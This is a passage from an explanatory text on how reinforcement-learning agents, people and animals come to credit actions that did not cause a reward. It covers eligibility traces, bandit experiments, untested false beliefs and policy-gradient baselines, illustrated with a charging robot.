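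More episodes don't help if the two actions always occur together. For example, the designers might give the robot two fixed routines, one with both the button press and the spin and one with neither. Each time the robot runs the first routine, a charge arrives, and the credit for spinning rises by 0.5 and the credit for pressing by 0.19. The spin's credit is never cancelled because the robot never spins without pressing the button. The log would look the same if the spin caused the charge and the button did nothing. To find out which action causes the charge, someone would have to let the robot press the button without spinning.

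### Short and long traces

The trace decay affects how far back credit reaches. The table shows how much credit an action receives for a surprising reward, with the discount still at 0.9.

| Trace decay (λ) | Last action before the reward | Three steps earlier | Ten steps earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.35 |

A short trace protects the agent from some lucky coincidences. Suppose the robot has learned that a certain room brings a charge on one visit in ten, so it gives the room a value of 0.1. One day it reaches the room through an unfamiliar corridor, and a charge happens to arrive. With a trace decay of 0, the robot uses what it already knows about the room, and the value of the corridor moves towards 0.09, the discounted value of the room. With a trace decay of 1, the value of the corridor moves towards 0.9, the discounted value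 of the charge, even though the corridor did not cause the charge.

A short trace spreads credit slowly. With a trace decay of 0, a reward changes only the value of the last step. The next episode can pass some of that value to the step before, and so on, so an action ten steps from the reward may take ten episodes to receive any credit. A long trace credits that action immediately, but it also credits every action in between. In the button example, even a trace decay of 1 gives more credit to rolling forward and reversing than to pressing the button. The effects of random choices at those steps would take many episodes to cancel out.

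No setting in the table gives the button more credit than the spin. A trace records when an action happened but not its effect. Daley and colleagues note that the other widely used ways of estimating returns in temporal-difference learning also favour recent events, though less strictly. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) reviews newer attempts to link actions with their long-term consequences.

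### A cause the agent cannot see

Whether the agent wrongly credits its most recent action depends largely on whether its state shows that the cause has already happened. Suppose that pressing the button lights a lamp, which stays on until the charge arrives. The robot learns that being at the last step with the lamp on is worth 1, so the prediction error when the charge arrives is zero and spinning gets no credit.

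The credit has moved back to the button. One step after the press, with the lamp on, the robot's value is 0.81, because the charge is two further steps away. Discounting this once more gives 0.73. The value before the press was only about 0.36, because the robot presses in only half of its episodes. The button therefore immediately gets a credit of about 0.36, nearly twice what it gets without the lamp, and chance in the last step no longer affects that credit. The robot may keep any preference for spinning that it gained before it learned what the lamp meant, since a prediction error of zero doesn't undo earlier mistakes.

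Without the lamp, the trace is the robot's only record of having pressed the button. If the trace decay is 0, the robot has no record. The press changes nothing the robot can see, so it produces no prediction error, and the trace is gone by the time the charge arrives. The robot could run a million episodes without learning what the button does. A longer trace solves this problem but also credits more actions that did not cause the charge.

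A trace cannot help when the cause is neither one of the agent's actions nor anything it can sense. If a caretaker in another room switches on the charger, the learning rule can divide the credit only among what it has recorded, such as the robot's recent movements. These mistakes should eventually cancel out if the caretaker's visits are unrelated to the robot's movements, but not if both depend on the same hidden factor. For example, if the robot tends to spin when the room is warm and the caretaker also tends to come then, the rule will keep giving spinning credit for the charge unless temperature is part of the robot's state.

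### People who knew about a delay

*Reward-Guided Learning with and without Causal Attribution* (Jocham, Brodersen and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people, who can learn a delay from instructions, ignore events that happen to fall close to a reward. Thirty volunteers watched shapes cross a screen one at a time, each taking 1.5 seconds. They could press a button to choose a shape, at a small cost, and each shape had its own changing chance of earning a reward. Any reward arrived exactly three seconds after the choice that earned it, by which time the volunteers had often chosen another shape.

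The researchers told the volunteers about the delay and gave them extensive practice. They also gave free rewards at random, in a different colour, and told the volunteers to ignore them. Someone who followed these instructions perfectly would become more likely to choose a shape again only if a reward came about three seconds after they chose it.

Most of the learning followed the three-second rule. But a reward that arrived within 1.5 seconds of choosing a shape also made the volunteers more likely to choose that shape again, although the choice could not have earned the reward. Rewards between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds after a choice had a weaker and statistically uncertain effect, and those after 3.5 seconds had none. The psychologist Edward Thorndike had described a similar "spread of effect" to neighbouring actions in 1933. Jocham and colleagues compare their result to superstitious behaviour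 in conditioning experiments.

Besides crediting choices made close in time to a reward, volunteers gave some of the credit to a shape they had chosen often in the previous 30 trials, even when the reward followed a different shape. An eligibility trace can produce a similar result, because repeated choices add to the same trace, but a trace with a decay of 0.72 would retain almost nothing of a choice made 30 steps earlier. The volunteers also chose more often overall when free rewards were frequent. These tendencies were only weakly related across individuals, so they may come from separate mechanisms.

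Brain scans were consistent with this behaviour. Rewards that came soon after an action produced stronger responses in the putamen and motor cortex, regions involved in habits and movement, especially in people who gave more credit to recent choices. People whose lateral orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, responded strongly to earned rewards gave less credit to the wrong choices. These are correlations in 23 people, so they don't show that any of these regions caused the behaviour.

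In a second experiment, Jocham and colleagues gave people different accounts of the same task. The reward always came after a random delay of up to three trials, but the researchers said in some blocks that the reward depended on the current choice, and in others that it depended on a choice one or two trials earlier. Participants credited whichever choice the instructions indicated. Their mistake came from a false account of the task, not from closeness in time. A person who understands that effects can be delayed may still credit the wrong action if they are mistaken about the delay.

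### Learning from details known to be irrelevant

An action that brings a reward can also include details that had no effect on the outcome. Someone who picks a winning card with the left hand may come to favour the left hand as well as the card. No choice of trace decay can separate the two, because both are equally close in time to the reward.

In *Working memory capacity estimates moderate value learning for outcome-irrelevant features*, Ben-Artzi, Luria and Shahar (2022) looked for this effect in 174 people who played a card game for money. The game was a bandit task, in which players repeatedly choose among options with unknown chances of reward. The computer placed two cards at random on the left and right, and players pressed the left or right key to choose one. Only the card affected the chance of winning. Before playing, everyone had to score full marks on a quiz that included a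 question about this rule.

The researchers then examined players' choices when the next offer contained two different cards, so the last result had no bearing on either. Players pressed the same key again 48 per cent of the time after a win and 45 per cent after no win. Only 55 per cent of individuals showed this effect. It was weaker in people with a larger working memory, the capacity to hold and use information over a few seconds. However, giving players extra things to remember during the game did not change the effect.

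In *Outcome-Irrelevant and State-Independent Learning Mechanisms in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Ben-Artzi and Shahar (2024) again found that people playing a bandit task developed preferences for positions they knew to be irrelevant. Their simulations suggest that the habit lowers performance in a stable environment but may help when conditions change unexpectedly. If position began to matter, a player who had been tracking it would adapt sooner. The simulations don't show that people evolved the habit for this reason.

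Players might have passed a quiz on the instructions without fully understanding them. To address this objection, Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, told some of their 504 players a story in which two coloured leaves fall from a magical tree, the wind blows them to the left or right, and a wizard pays for the colours he likes. These players chose the same side again 47 per cent of the time after a reward and 44 per cent of the time without one, compared with 48 and 43 per cent for players given ordinary instructions. The story may have weakened the effect a little, but the comparison was inconclusive.

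Rewards from two trials earlier also influenced the choice of side, about half as strongly as rewards from the most recent trial. The influence of rewards from three trials earlier was too weak to be certain. We would expect this gradual decline if people kept a running value for each side and updated it after every result.

Another 158 people played the story version for three days, with 200 trials a day. The influence of reward on their choice of side roughly doubled between the first day and the third. A separate estimate from a learning model also suggested an increase, but with less certainty. In both groups, players who gave more weight to position were less likely to choose the better colour and earned less.

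Ben-Artzi and colleagues found the same result when location determined the reward and colour was irrelevant. They also found it after controlling for Pavlovian associations, which people might form by seeing a reward next to a colour or on one side of the screen. Pavlovian learning was a rival explanation for much of the pigeons' behaviour, but the human effect seems to depend on having chosen the side or colour.

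The effect in each of these studies is only a few percentage points, and people mostly learned what they were supposed to. But understanding the task did not prevent the error. A learning program of the kind Sutton described has no such understanding, apart from whatever its designers build into the state.

### Learning from rates instead of pairings

Some psychologists reject the idea that learning starts with the pairing of events in time. In *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) argue that animals measure how long events last, count rewards and work out how often rewards come under different conditions. In their view, a rat learns about a tone because the tone changes how soon the rat should expect food, not because the tone and food occur close together.

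They measure this by dividing the rate of reward in the better condition by the overall rate. In one experiment, rats received food about every 20 seconds during silences that averaged 20 seconds, and never during the 40-second tones in between. That is three pellets a minute in silence and one a minute overall, so the ratio is 3. The logarithm of this ratio is the information that the end of the tone provides. If food were equally frequent in both conditions, the ratio would be 1 and the information would be zero.

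The theory and pairing make different predictions. If pairing drives learning, longer silences should help rats learn to tell silence from tone, because more food arrives in each silence. Longer tones should not affect how well they eventually do so, because no food comes during a tone. Balsam and colleagues found the opposite. Among rats that heard 80-second tones, those with 20-second silences ended up with a larger difference in behaviour between tone and silence than those with 80-second silences, and needed fewer pellets to learn it. The ratios are 5 and 2 respectively, so the result fits the theory.

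Balsam and colleagues add several older findings that are hard to explain by pairing. Animals can learn to connect a signal with food that comes minutes or even hours later. They also learn no more slowly when food follows the signal only some of the time. A trace that fades by a fixed proportion at every step would not easily explain learning over delays of minutes or hours.

Defenders of pairing can account for some effects of contingency by treating a long tone or silence as a series of short trials, some with food and some without. Balsam and colleagues object that nothing in the experiment determines how many trials there are, so the theorist has to invent them. This objection has less force against a computer program, whose designers do divide time into steps, but it still identifies a weakness, because the credit an action gets depends on the step length they choose. If the designers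 made each step ten times shorter and left the other settings alone, the button would be 30 steps from the charge instead of three, and its credit would fall from 0.37 to about 0.00005, even though the button and the charger had not changed.

Rothschild gives the older view some support by arguing that the success of modern AI weakens the claim that gradual, error-driven learning is too limited to explain human abilities. But he notes that AI systems train on far more data than any person encounters. The success of such learning in computers does not show that rats or people rely on it, and the experiments with tones are better evidence about rats.

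The two accounts differ less over a long run than after a single reward. In the button example, credit for the spin eventually averaged zero, and comparing rates would give the same result. A learner that compared rates could also make mistakes early, because one lucky charge during a brief spin would make spinning look very productive.

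## False beliefs that the agent never tests, 1974 onward

An early lucky charge does no lasting harm if the robot keeps trying its other actions and finds that charges arrive just as often. But a learner that stops trying other actions can hold a false belief indefinitely without meeting any evidence against it. This happens to simple programs, and economists have shown since 1974 that it can also happen to ideal reasoners who weigh all evidence correctly.

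### A robot that keeps turning

Suppose the ceiling charger now runs all the time and gives the robot a reward of 1 at every step, whatever it does. The robot can turn, blink its lamp or stand still. Turning uses energy worth 0.3, so it brings a net reward of 0.7, while the other two actions bring the full 1. The values of all three actions start at 0 and, as before, move one tenth of the way towards each reward.

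A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest value. If this robot happens to try turning first, the value of turning rises to 0.07 while the other values stay at 0, so it turns again. The value climbs towards 0.7 and the robot keeps turning forever. Like the robot that spun under the timer, it never tests the alternatives, but this one loses 300 units of reward every thousand steps as a result.

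Random exploration eventually corrects the mistake. Suppose the robot picks one of its three actions at random on 10 per cent of steps. It then blinks its lamp about once in 30 steps. After n trials the value of blinking is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.69 after 11 trials and 0.72 after 12, so blinking overtakes turning on its 12th trial, after about 360 steps. Standing still has the same chance of overtaking turning, so one of the two will usually do so a little sooner.

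A habit lasts longer when it carries a smaller penalty. If the penalty for turning were only 0.01, blinking would need 44 trials, or about 1,320 steps, to catch up. With no penalty, the alternatives would probably never catch up, because the robot turns far more often and so brings the value of turning closer to 1.

The designers can also change the starting values. Suppose all three start at 2, which is more than any action can earn. The first turn lowers the value of turning to 1.87, so the robot tries another action, whose value falls to 1.9. It keeps switching, without any random exploration, as the value of turning sinks towards 0.7 and the other two sink towards 1. Within 82 steps, it has turned 14 times and the value of turning has dropped below 1, so the robot never turns again.

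In this example any starting value above 0.7 would work, but designers need a rough idea of the available rewards to choose one. The effect of a high starting value also fades as the robot learns, so if standing still later became harmful and then safe again, the robot might not find out that it was safe.

Guo reports in *Why so gloomy?* that people playing bandit games seem to start by underestimating how often the options pay. In simulations, this pessimism increased long-term winnings for a learner that wrongly assumed the odds kept changing and chose by a softmax rule, which favours the better-looking options without always taking the best one. Such a learner keeps sampling the alternatives, so low expectations do not trap it as they do the greedy robot.

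### Good reasons to stop experimenting

Exploring at random on a fixed share of steps is crude. An ideal learner would test only when the benefit of knowing the result outweighed the loss from testing. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974), the economist Michael Rothschild applied this idea to a seller who does not know how customers will respond to different prices. According to Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, he asked whether a seller who experiments optimally among a limited set of prices is certain to learn the truth eventually. In general, the seller is not certain to learn it.

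A small example shows why. A shopkeeper makes a steady profit of £5 per customer at the usual price. At a higher price she would make £10 from each customer who bought, and she thinks that either 80 per cent or 20 per cent would buy, with equal probability. She values profit from each customer at 0.9 times the same profit from the customer before. Her best plan is to try the higher price and return permanently to the usual one if refusals ever outnumber sales by two. At that point, the probability that the higher price is better has fallen to 1 in 17, and another test is not worth the expected loss.

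If 80 per cent of customers would in fact pay the higher price, it would bring in an average of £8 per customer. There is still a 1 in 16 chance that refusals will at some point outnumber sales by two, and the shop will then return to the usual price for good, losing £3 per customer. Sales at the usual price don't show it how many customers would pay the higher one. A more patient shop, with a discount factor of 0.99, keeps trying the higher price until refusals outnumber sales by three, which reduces its chance of making the mistake to 1 in 64.

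The shop is wrong about prices, which do affect its sales, but the same reasoning can sustain a superstition. Someone who skips an easy ritual twice and has bad luck both times may reasonably go back to it and never learn that it made no difference.

Learning can also stop because the learner's preferred action produces no useful evidence. Harrison and colleagues study a seller who always charges whatever price looks best for the next customer. In one of their examples, demand falls either steeply or gently as the price rises, and the two demand curves cross at a price of 1, where half the customers buy in either case. If the seller thinks the gentle curve is two-thirds likely, the price that looks best is 1. A sale is then equally likely under both curves, so the seller's beliefs never change. The seller earns 0.50 per customer on average, but could earn 0.54 if demand is steep or 0.53 if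 it is gentle.

Harrison and colleagues show that a seller who starts with different beliefs can also drift towards this uninformative price. They note that Andrew McLennan found in 1984 that the same thing can happen to a seller who plans optimally for the distant future. The turning robot has a similar problem, since it would see a charge during a turn whether or not turning helped.

Agents that share information may still leave a false belief untested, because each may leave the experiments to someone else. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) considers learners who act on shared experience but are reluctant to explore for the benefit of others. Such groups can settle on an inferior option, and earlier proofs show that this happens with positive probability in a wide variety of learning problems.

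### Avoidance after bad luck

A coincidence can make a learner avoid a harmless action, just as it can make one repeat a useless action. Suppose the charger is off, standing still earns nothing, and each trip to the window earns the robot 0.2 from sunlight. On the first trip, a fault unrelated to the window drains 1 from the battery. The net reward of −0.8 lowers the trip's estimated value from 0 to −0.08. Four uneventful trips would raise the estimate above zero, but a greedy robot never makes them because standing still has a higher estimated value.

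An avoidant superstition is a false belief that an agent never tests because it avoids the action involved. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* gives the human examples of spilling salt and breaking mirrors, which people avoid because they expect misfortune to follow. Few people who avoid breaking mirrors will ever break enough of them to test the belief.

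A fault that happens once can cause longer-lasting avoidance than one that keeps recurring at random. If the fault kept recurring, the robot would be more likely to try the window again, because some of the losses would occur while it was standing still and would lower the value of standing still below that of the trip.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's joke that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one either. They proposed that ordinary learning can make a person or an organisation cautious and resistant to change, because a learner that repeats its successes stops gathering information about whatever went badly at first. People often attribute such behaviour to the character of the person or organisation.

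Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a learner discovers when it has overestimated an option because it keeps choosing it, but underestimates persist because the learner avoids those options.

The resulting bias can be large. For example, a gamble that wins 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 1 with probability 0.4 gains 0.2 on average. A learner that keeps playing unless its average result falls below zero will eventually give up this profitable gamble two times out of three. If the odds are reversed, so that the gamble loses 0.2 on average, the same learner is certain to give it up eventually. The learner therefore corrects every overestimate of the bad gamble, but in most cases it permanently rejects the good one.

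Denrell shows that a bias remains even if the learner samples a poor-looking option less often instead of avoiding it completely. Suppose an option is worth 0 on average, but the first trial gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. The learner tries it nine more times after a +1, but only once more after a −1. If it then averages all its results, the expected estimate is +0.1 in the first case and −0.5 in the second. The average estimate over many learners is therefore −0.2.

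### The river and the lightning bolt

*Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* distinguishes between passive learning, in which we observe the results of what we already do, and active learning, in which we try other things to see what happens. Passive learning can lead to what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium, in which everyone's beliefs are correct about the events they observe but may be wrong about the results of actions that nobody takes.

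Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, asked which false beliefs would survive among patient people who do experiment. They used "superstition" to mean any objectively false belief, a broader category than habits created by accidental reward. Their example was the second law in the Code of Hammurabi, from ancient Babylon, which required a person accused of a crime to leap into the river. If he sank, his accuser took his house. If he survived, the authorities put the accuser to death and he took the accuser's house. The law seems to be based on the belief that guilty people are more likely to drown.

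If people would believe that, why did the lawmakers not simply announce that lightning strikes criminals? It would have been cheaper, as it needs no witnesses or judges. Fudenberg and Levine answer that the belief about lightning would not last. Young people who expected to live a long time would commit a few crimes to see what happened and discover that lightning struck criminals no more often than anyone else. Many would then continue.

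The river is harder to test. In Fudenberg and Levine's simplified game, a suspect decides whether to commit a crime, and a witness then decides whether to accuse the criminal or an innocent person. Suppose the river drowns half of those who enter it, guilty or not. Drowning or execution has a payoff of −100, and a successful crime or a false accusation has a payoff of 10. A truthful witness sends the criminal to the river, which makes his expected payoff 10 − 50 = −40, so he is better off not committing the crime.

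A truthful witness faces execution half the time, so his expected payoff is −50. Accusing an innocent person would actually give him an expected payoff of 10 − 50 = −40, which is slightly better. But he believes that the river always spares the innocent, so he thinks a lie would lead to certain execution and a payoff of −90. He therefore tells the truth and never discovers his error. The game does not let the witness stay silent, but Fudenberg and Levine argue that adding this option would change nothing if he cared enough about seeing the criminal punished.

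A patient witness might still consider lying once to learn how the river works, but the value of that knowledge depends on how often he can use it. If he discounts the future by 5 per cent a year and expects to be a witness every year, an extra 10 each time is worth 190 to him today. If he expects to be a witness once a century, it is worth only 1.9, far too little to risk a loss that he puts at 40. Because the belief deters crime, there are few crimes to witness, so witnesses have little reason to test it.

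Fudenberg and Levine found that patient, rational learners eliminate false beliefs about what follows a single departure from their usual behaviour. False beliefs about what follows a second departure can survive, because learners seldom reach the point where they could test them. Impatient learners can keep a much wider range of false beliefs, since they care only about the current reward and have no reason to experiment.

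The river is necessary for this result. In a variant without it, the court always punishes the person the witness accuses and never the witness. The witness then knows that lying brings him 10 and telling the truth brings him nothing, so he lies. Once criminals learn that witnesses do not accuse them, they have no reason to stop committing crimes.

Fudenberg and Levine recognised that people in Babylon must have committed some crimes and made some false accusations for other reasons. For any given level of patience, the superstition survives if these crimes and accusations are rare enough. If crimes are common, witnesses get more opportunities and have more reason to experiment. They also assumed that knowledge outlives the people the river kills, perhaps because families or gangs pass it on. Their theory shows how the belief could have lasted, but they offered no historical evidence that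 it lasted for this reason.

A belief lasts much longer under random exploration if the only way to test it is to take two particular unusual actions in a row. A robot that explores on 10 per cent of steps, with three actions to choose from, takes a particular unusual action about once in 30 steps. It takes two particular unusual actions in succession only about once in 900 attempts.

### Acting on weak evidence

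Natural selection faces a different problem from a shop or a witness, since it can favour a rule of behaviour that is usually wrong. Foster and Kokko's model leads to a simple inequality that resembles a bet. Mills (2011), in *Evolutionary reasons for believing in luck*, illustrates it with a mouse that hears a rustle in the grass. Hiding pays if

probability of a cat × loss avoided by hiding > cost of hiding

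Suppose a cat causes one in 50 of the rustles a mouse hears, and that being caught is a loss of 100 and hiding a loss of 1. Ignoring a rustle then carries an average loss of 2, so the mouse does best to hide every time, although 49 of every 50 retreats are unnecessary. Because hiding reduces the mouse's risk overall, it is a sensible precaution and not a superstition. Foster and Kokko also consider animals that cannot tell real causes from similar events that have no effect. Selection can then favour reacting to both.

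The mouse in this example does not learn. In 2011 the biologists Kevin Abbott and Thomas Sherratt used another version of the two-armed bandit, with repeated trials, to model an animal that does. The animal knows what one option brings but is uncertain about the other, and it follows the strategy that best balances learning against immediate gain. According to Katatrepsis' *Evolution of superstition* (2011), the animal in this model is superstitious if it chooses the less profitable option.

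Abbott and Sherratt found that superstition is more likely when the animal gives up little compared with the benefit it perceives, and when it starts out believing in the superstition. The first finding agrees with the turning robot, which took longer to abandon a habit when it gave up less by keeping it. Abbott and Sherratt's animals, however, were experimenting as well as their information allowed.

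Katatrepsis reports that, in the model, more time to learn makes superstition less likely. But according to the paper's abstract, which Mills reproduces, the effect of extra trials depends on the animal's initial beliefs. Mills explains that someone who believes in a lucky charm will tend to lose faith after carrying it many times. A sceptic with only a few trials would have little reason to try the charm, but with many trials might have enough good luck to start believing.

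The kind of uncertainty also affected the result. This makes sense because a person unsure what happens with the charm can learn by carrying it, but a person unsure what happens without it can learn only by leaving it at home.

Killeen, who had tested whether pigeons could recognise the effects of their own actions, thought the model left out a benefit of superstition. He told Mills that knocking on wood feels good because it gives people a semblance of control. If so, people might keep the ritual even after discovering that it does not change their luck.

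### An uncontrollable game with four keys

These theories predict that people who are doing well will experiment less and so find it harder to notice that their actions have no effect. Lu, Teng and Zhang (2024), in *The Development of Superstitions in Uncontrollable Environment*, studied this with 281 people who played an online game. In each of 100 rounds, a player entered any sequence of presses on four keys, then learned whether it had produced gems. In fact, the computer gave out gems at random, with a chance of 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent depending on the player's group.

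Players in the 10 per cent group explored the most, and exploration fell as the reward rate rose. Lu and colleagues measured exploration by entropy, which is higher when someone spreads their choices over many sequences instead of repeating a few. Players in the groups with higher reward rates also rated untried sequences as less likely to succeed than ones they had already tried, although all sequences were equally useless.

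In the four groups with reward rates up to 70 per cent, people were more likely to repeat a sequence after a win than after a loss, by at least 15 percentage points. In the 90 per cent group the difference was only 4 points and statistically uncertain, which suggests that an occasional loss did little to make these players try a different sequence.

Players with higher reward rates also felt more in control, but this feeling levelled off once the reward rate reached about 50 per cent, while exploration continued to fall at higher rates, so reduced exploration cannot fully explain the belief. The reward rate players thought they had received predicted their sense of control better than the actual rate did. Players who felt more in control also overestimated low reward rates by more.

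Half the players predicted their chance of success in every round and rated their control every ten rounds. Higher predictions were followed by higher ratings of control, and vice versa. Lu and colleagues suggest that each may strengthen the other, though these correlations do not prove it. The questions may have affected these players, who explored less but estimated their reward rates more accurately and felt less in control than the half who answered only at the end.

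Every sequence was equally good, so players who repeated an old one lost only the chance to learn that the keys did not matter. A player who wanted to maximise gems had little reason to care about that. The turning robot is in the same position when turning carries no penalty.

### Rare harm and unmeasured harm

When turning costs 0.3 on every step, a few trials of another action are enough to expose the waste. A rare accident is much harder to detect. Suppose turning uses no energy but knocks over a heater once in 10,000 turns, and the robot turns 2,000 times during training. The probability that it finishes training without an accident is

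(1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

About 82 per cent of such robots will therefore leave training with no evidence against turning. A robot would have to turn about 30,000 times to have a 95 per cent chance of causing at least one accident. If the developers install 1,000 copies that each turn 100 times a day, they should expect about ten accidents a day.

If a robot's true accident rate were one in 670 turns, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 2,000 turns safely. So 2,000 turns without an accident are not enough to show even that accidents are as rare as one in 10,000.

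Extra exploration helps less here than it did with the constant penalty. The robot earns 1 for standing still, the same as for a safe turn, so changing its behavior gains it nothing. Exploration may even delay the discovery, because a robot that tries other actions more often turns less and is less likely to have its accident during training.

A single accident in training may end the habit. With a penalty of 1,000 and a learning rate of 0.1, the value of turning falls from 1 to −99, and a greedy robot stops turning at once. The new value greatly exaggerates the danger, since the average penalty from accidents is only 0.1 per turn. This does no harm if turning is useless, but the robot would struggle if it later had to turn to get through a door. One chance event may thus determine whether the robot keeps a dangerous habit or becomes too cautious.

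These calculations assume that the accident lowers the reward. If the robot's reward measures only the state of its battery, the value of turning stays at 1 whether the robot knocks over the heater once in 10,000 turns or every time. More training, optimistic starting values and exploration will not help, because the reward is the same for a safe turn and one that starts a fire. Its designers would have to check the room as well as the battery to discover the damage.

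## Policy gradients that reinforce whatever was tried, 1992 onward

The greedy robot kept turning because it always took the action with the highest value. Policy gradient rules adjust the probability of each action directly, without comparing values, and the agent picks its actions at random according to those probabilities. The simplest of these rules strengthen whatever the robot did before a positive reward, including actions that had no effect on the reward. The robot can therefore still get stuck, although this seems less likely because it might try any action at any time.

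### The REINFORCE rule

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described a whole family of such rules and named it REINFORCE. After each action, the agent changes every adjustable number in its policy, w, by

Δw = α(r − b) × ∂ln π(a)/∂w

Here α is the learning rate, r is the reward, and b is the baseline, a reference reward that the designers choose or the agent estimates. The last factor is how quickly the log-probability of the action just taken rises as w increases. The update makes that action more likely if the reward exceeds the baseline and less likely if it falls short. Such rules are now called policy gradients.

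Williams proved that the average update never points in a direction that lowers expected reward, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action just taken. But he had no general theory of where a single run would end.

When a reward arrives only at the end of an episode, the rule adds up the last factor over all the steps and multiplies the total by that reward. In the earlier example with the wall button, an eligibility trace gave the final spin more credit than the button press. REINFORCE applies the same reward to the press, the spin, and the rolling and reversing in between. Williams observed that this spreads credit or blame evenly over the past and makes learning especially slow.

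### A constant reward and a lucky start

Skinner's feeder is easy to reproduce with this rule. Suppose the ceiling charger gives the robot a reward of 1 at every step, and the robot can either spin or stand still, at no cost. It holds a preference for each action, also called a logit, and a softmax formula turns these into probabilities. With two actions, the probability of spinning depends only on its lead, which is the preference for spinning minus the preference for standing still:

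π = 1/(1 + e^−lead)

The lead starts at 0, so π is 0.50. With a step size of 1 and no baseline, each spin raises the lead by 2(1 − π), and each step of standing still lowers it by 2π.

If the robot happens to spin first, the lead rises to 1 and the probability of spinning rises to 0.73. A second spin raises the probability to 0.82. If the robot stands still at the second step instead, the probability drops to 0.39, even though the charger did the same thing in every case.

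The average change in the lead is zero:

π × 2(1 − π) − (1 − π) × 2π = 0

This is what we want, because neither action affects the charge. But the variance of the change is 4π(1 − π), which equals 1 at the start, so the lead drifts at random. About a third of such robots would take the same action in all of their first ten steps, compared with one in 512 if they chose by a fair coin toss at each step. After those ten steps, the probability of that action would be 0.95.

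The habit is not permanent. As the robot becomes more likely to spin, each further spin changes the lead less. After t spins in a row, the probability of standing still is about 1/(2t). The sum of these probabilities grows without limit as the run continues, so the robot is certain to stand still eventually. But after 1,000 spins in a row, it has about an even chance of spinning another 3,000 times without a break. In the long run it moves back and forth between nearly always spinning and nearly always standing still, and spends most of its time close to one of these extremes.

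### What a baseline does

With a baseline of 1, the reward minus the baseline is always zero, so the lead does not drift. A good baseline cancels the reward the agent would have received anyway.

The robot doesn't know this amount in advance, so it needs an estimate. Williams described using a running average of past rewards, and people who train language models often use the average reward of several answers to the same question. Suppose the robot's baseline starts at 0 and afterwards equals the last reward. If the robot spins first, the probability of spinning rises to 0.73. Every later update is zero, so the baseline prevents further drift but doesn't undo that first accidental increase.

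A baseline can also be too high. If it is 2, each charge counts as −1, and a first spin lowers the probability of spinning from 0.50 to 0.27. The robot will then probably stand still, which raises the probability of spinning to 0.39. Baselines of 0 and 2 give updates with the same average and variance, but the robot tends to repeat an action when the baseline is 0 and switch when it is 2.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, called these patterns committal and non-committal behaviour. They showed that the difference can determine which action an agent settles on when some actions are better than others. Until then, researchers had mostly valued baselines for reducing the variance of the updates.

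Most of Chung and colleagues' results concern the natural policy gradient, a variant that in effect divides each update by the probability of the action taken. In one test, two actions gave rewards of 1 and 0, and the baseline was −1. Subtracting −1 from every reward is the same as adding 1, so the agent learned as if it received an extra reward of 1 at every step, whichever action it took. They ran the test 100 times at each of three step sizes, for 200 steps per run. The agent settled on the worse action in 5, 14 and 22 per cent of runs, from the smallest step size to the largest. That action gave no reward, so only the constant bonus could have strengthened it.

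Chung and colleagues proved that, with any fixed negative baseline and any fixed step size, this agent has some chance of choosing the worse action forever. A baseline between 0 and 1 prevents this, because the better action then counts as a gain and the worse one as a loss, so every update favours the better action. Williams had made the same point about a baseline between two rewards.

Another example shows that reducing variance is not enough to ensure that an agent finds the best action. Three actions gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the agent initially had an 88 per cent chance of choosing the worst action and less than a 1 per cent chance of choosing the best. The baseline that minimised the variance could fall below 0.7. Choosing the second-best action then made the agent more likely to choose it again, and some runs became stuck on it. With a baseline between 0.7 and 1, the agent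 was certain to find the best action, although its updates varied more. But to choose such a baseline, designers would need to know roughly what rewards the two best actions give.

A more practical baseline is the average reward under the current policy. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the natural policy gradient reaches the best policy with this baseline, even though the variance of its updates remains unbounded. The baseline works by making the updates less aggressive. When the agent nearly always takes one action, its average reward is close to that action's reward, so repeating the action changes the policy little.

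Chung and colleagues also tested an agent in a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the neighbouring rooms and 1 in the furthest. With a baseline well below the minimum-variance level, the natural policy gradient got stuck on a policy that reached no goal before time ran out. The agent did better with higher baselines but still fell short of the best policy. With the ordinary policy gradient, the same changes to the baseline made little difference, and in a further test a higher baseline lowered performance.

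### Rules that never recover

Premature commitment means committing to an action before learning enough about the others. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, worked out which rules can make this mistake permanently. They imagined an agent that keeps drawing the same action and asked how fast the combined probability of all the others shrinks. A rule's committal rate is 1 if that probability shrinks in proportion to 1/t, 2 if it shrinks in proportion to 1/t², and infinite if it shrinks exponentially.

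The threshold is a rate of 1 because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … has a finite sum. With a rate above 1, the agent's remaining chances of trying something else add up to a finite total, so it may never try anything else. The ordinary softmax policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1.

The table shows the results of three rules, all without a baseline, for the robot that receives a reward of 1 at every step. The second is linear reward-inaction, an older rule that Williams showed belongs to the REINFORCE family. It moves the probability of a rewarded action a fixed fraction of the way towards 1, here one half. The other two rules use a step size of 1.

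| Rule | Probability of spinning after one, two and three spins | Chance of repeating the first action forever |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax policy gradient | 0.73, 0.82, 0.87 | 0 |
| Linear reward-inaction | 0.75, 0.88, 0.94 | 58% |
| Natural policy gradient | 0.88, 0.96, 0.98 | 82% |

Under the last two rules, the remaining robots switch actions at least once, but they too end up repeating one action forever. All three rules have an average change of zero here, so you can't tell from the average which ones lock robots into one action.

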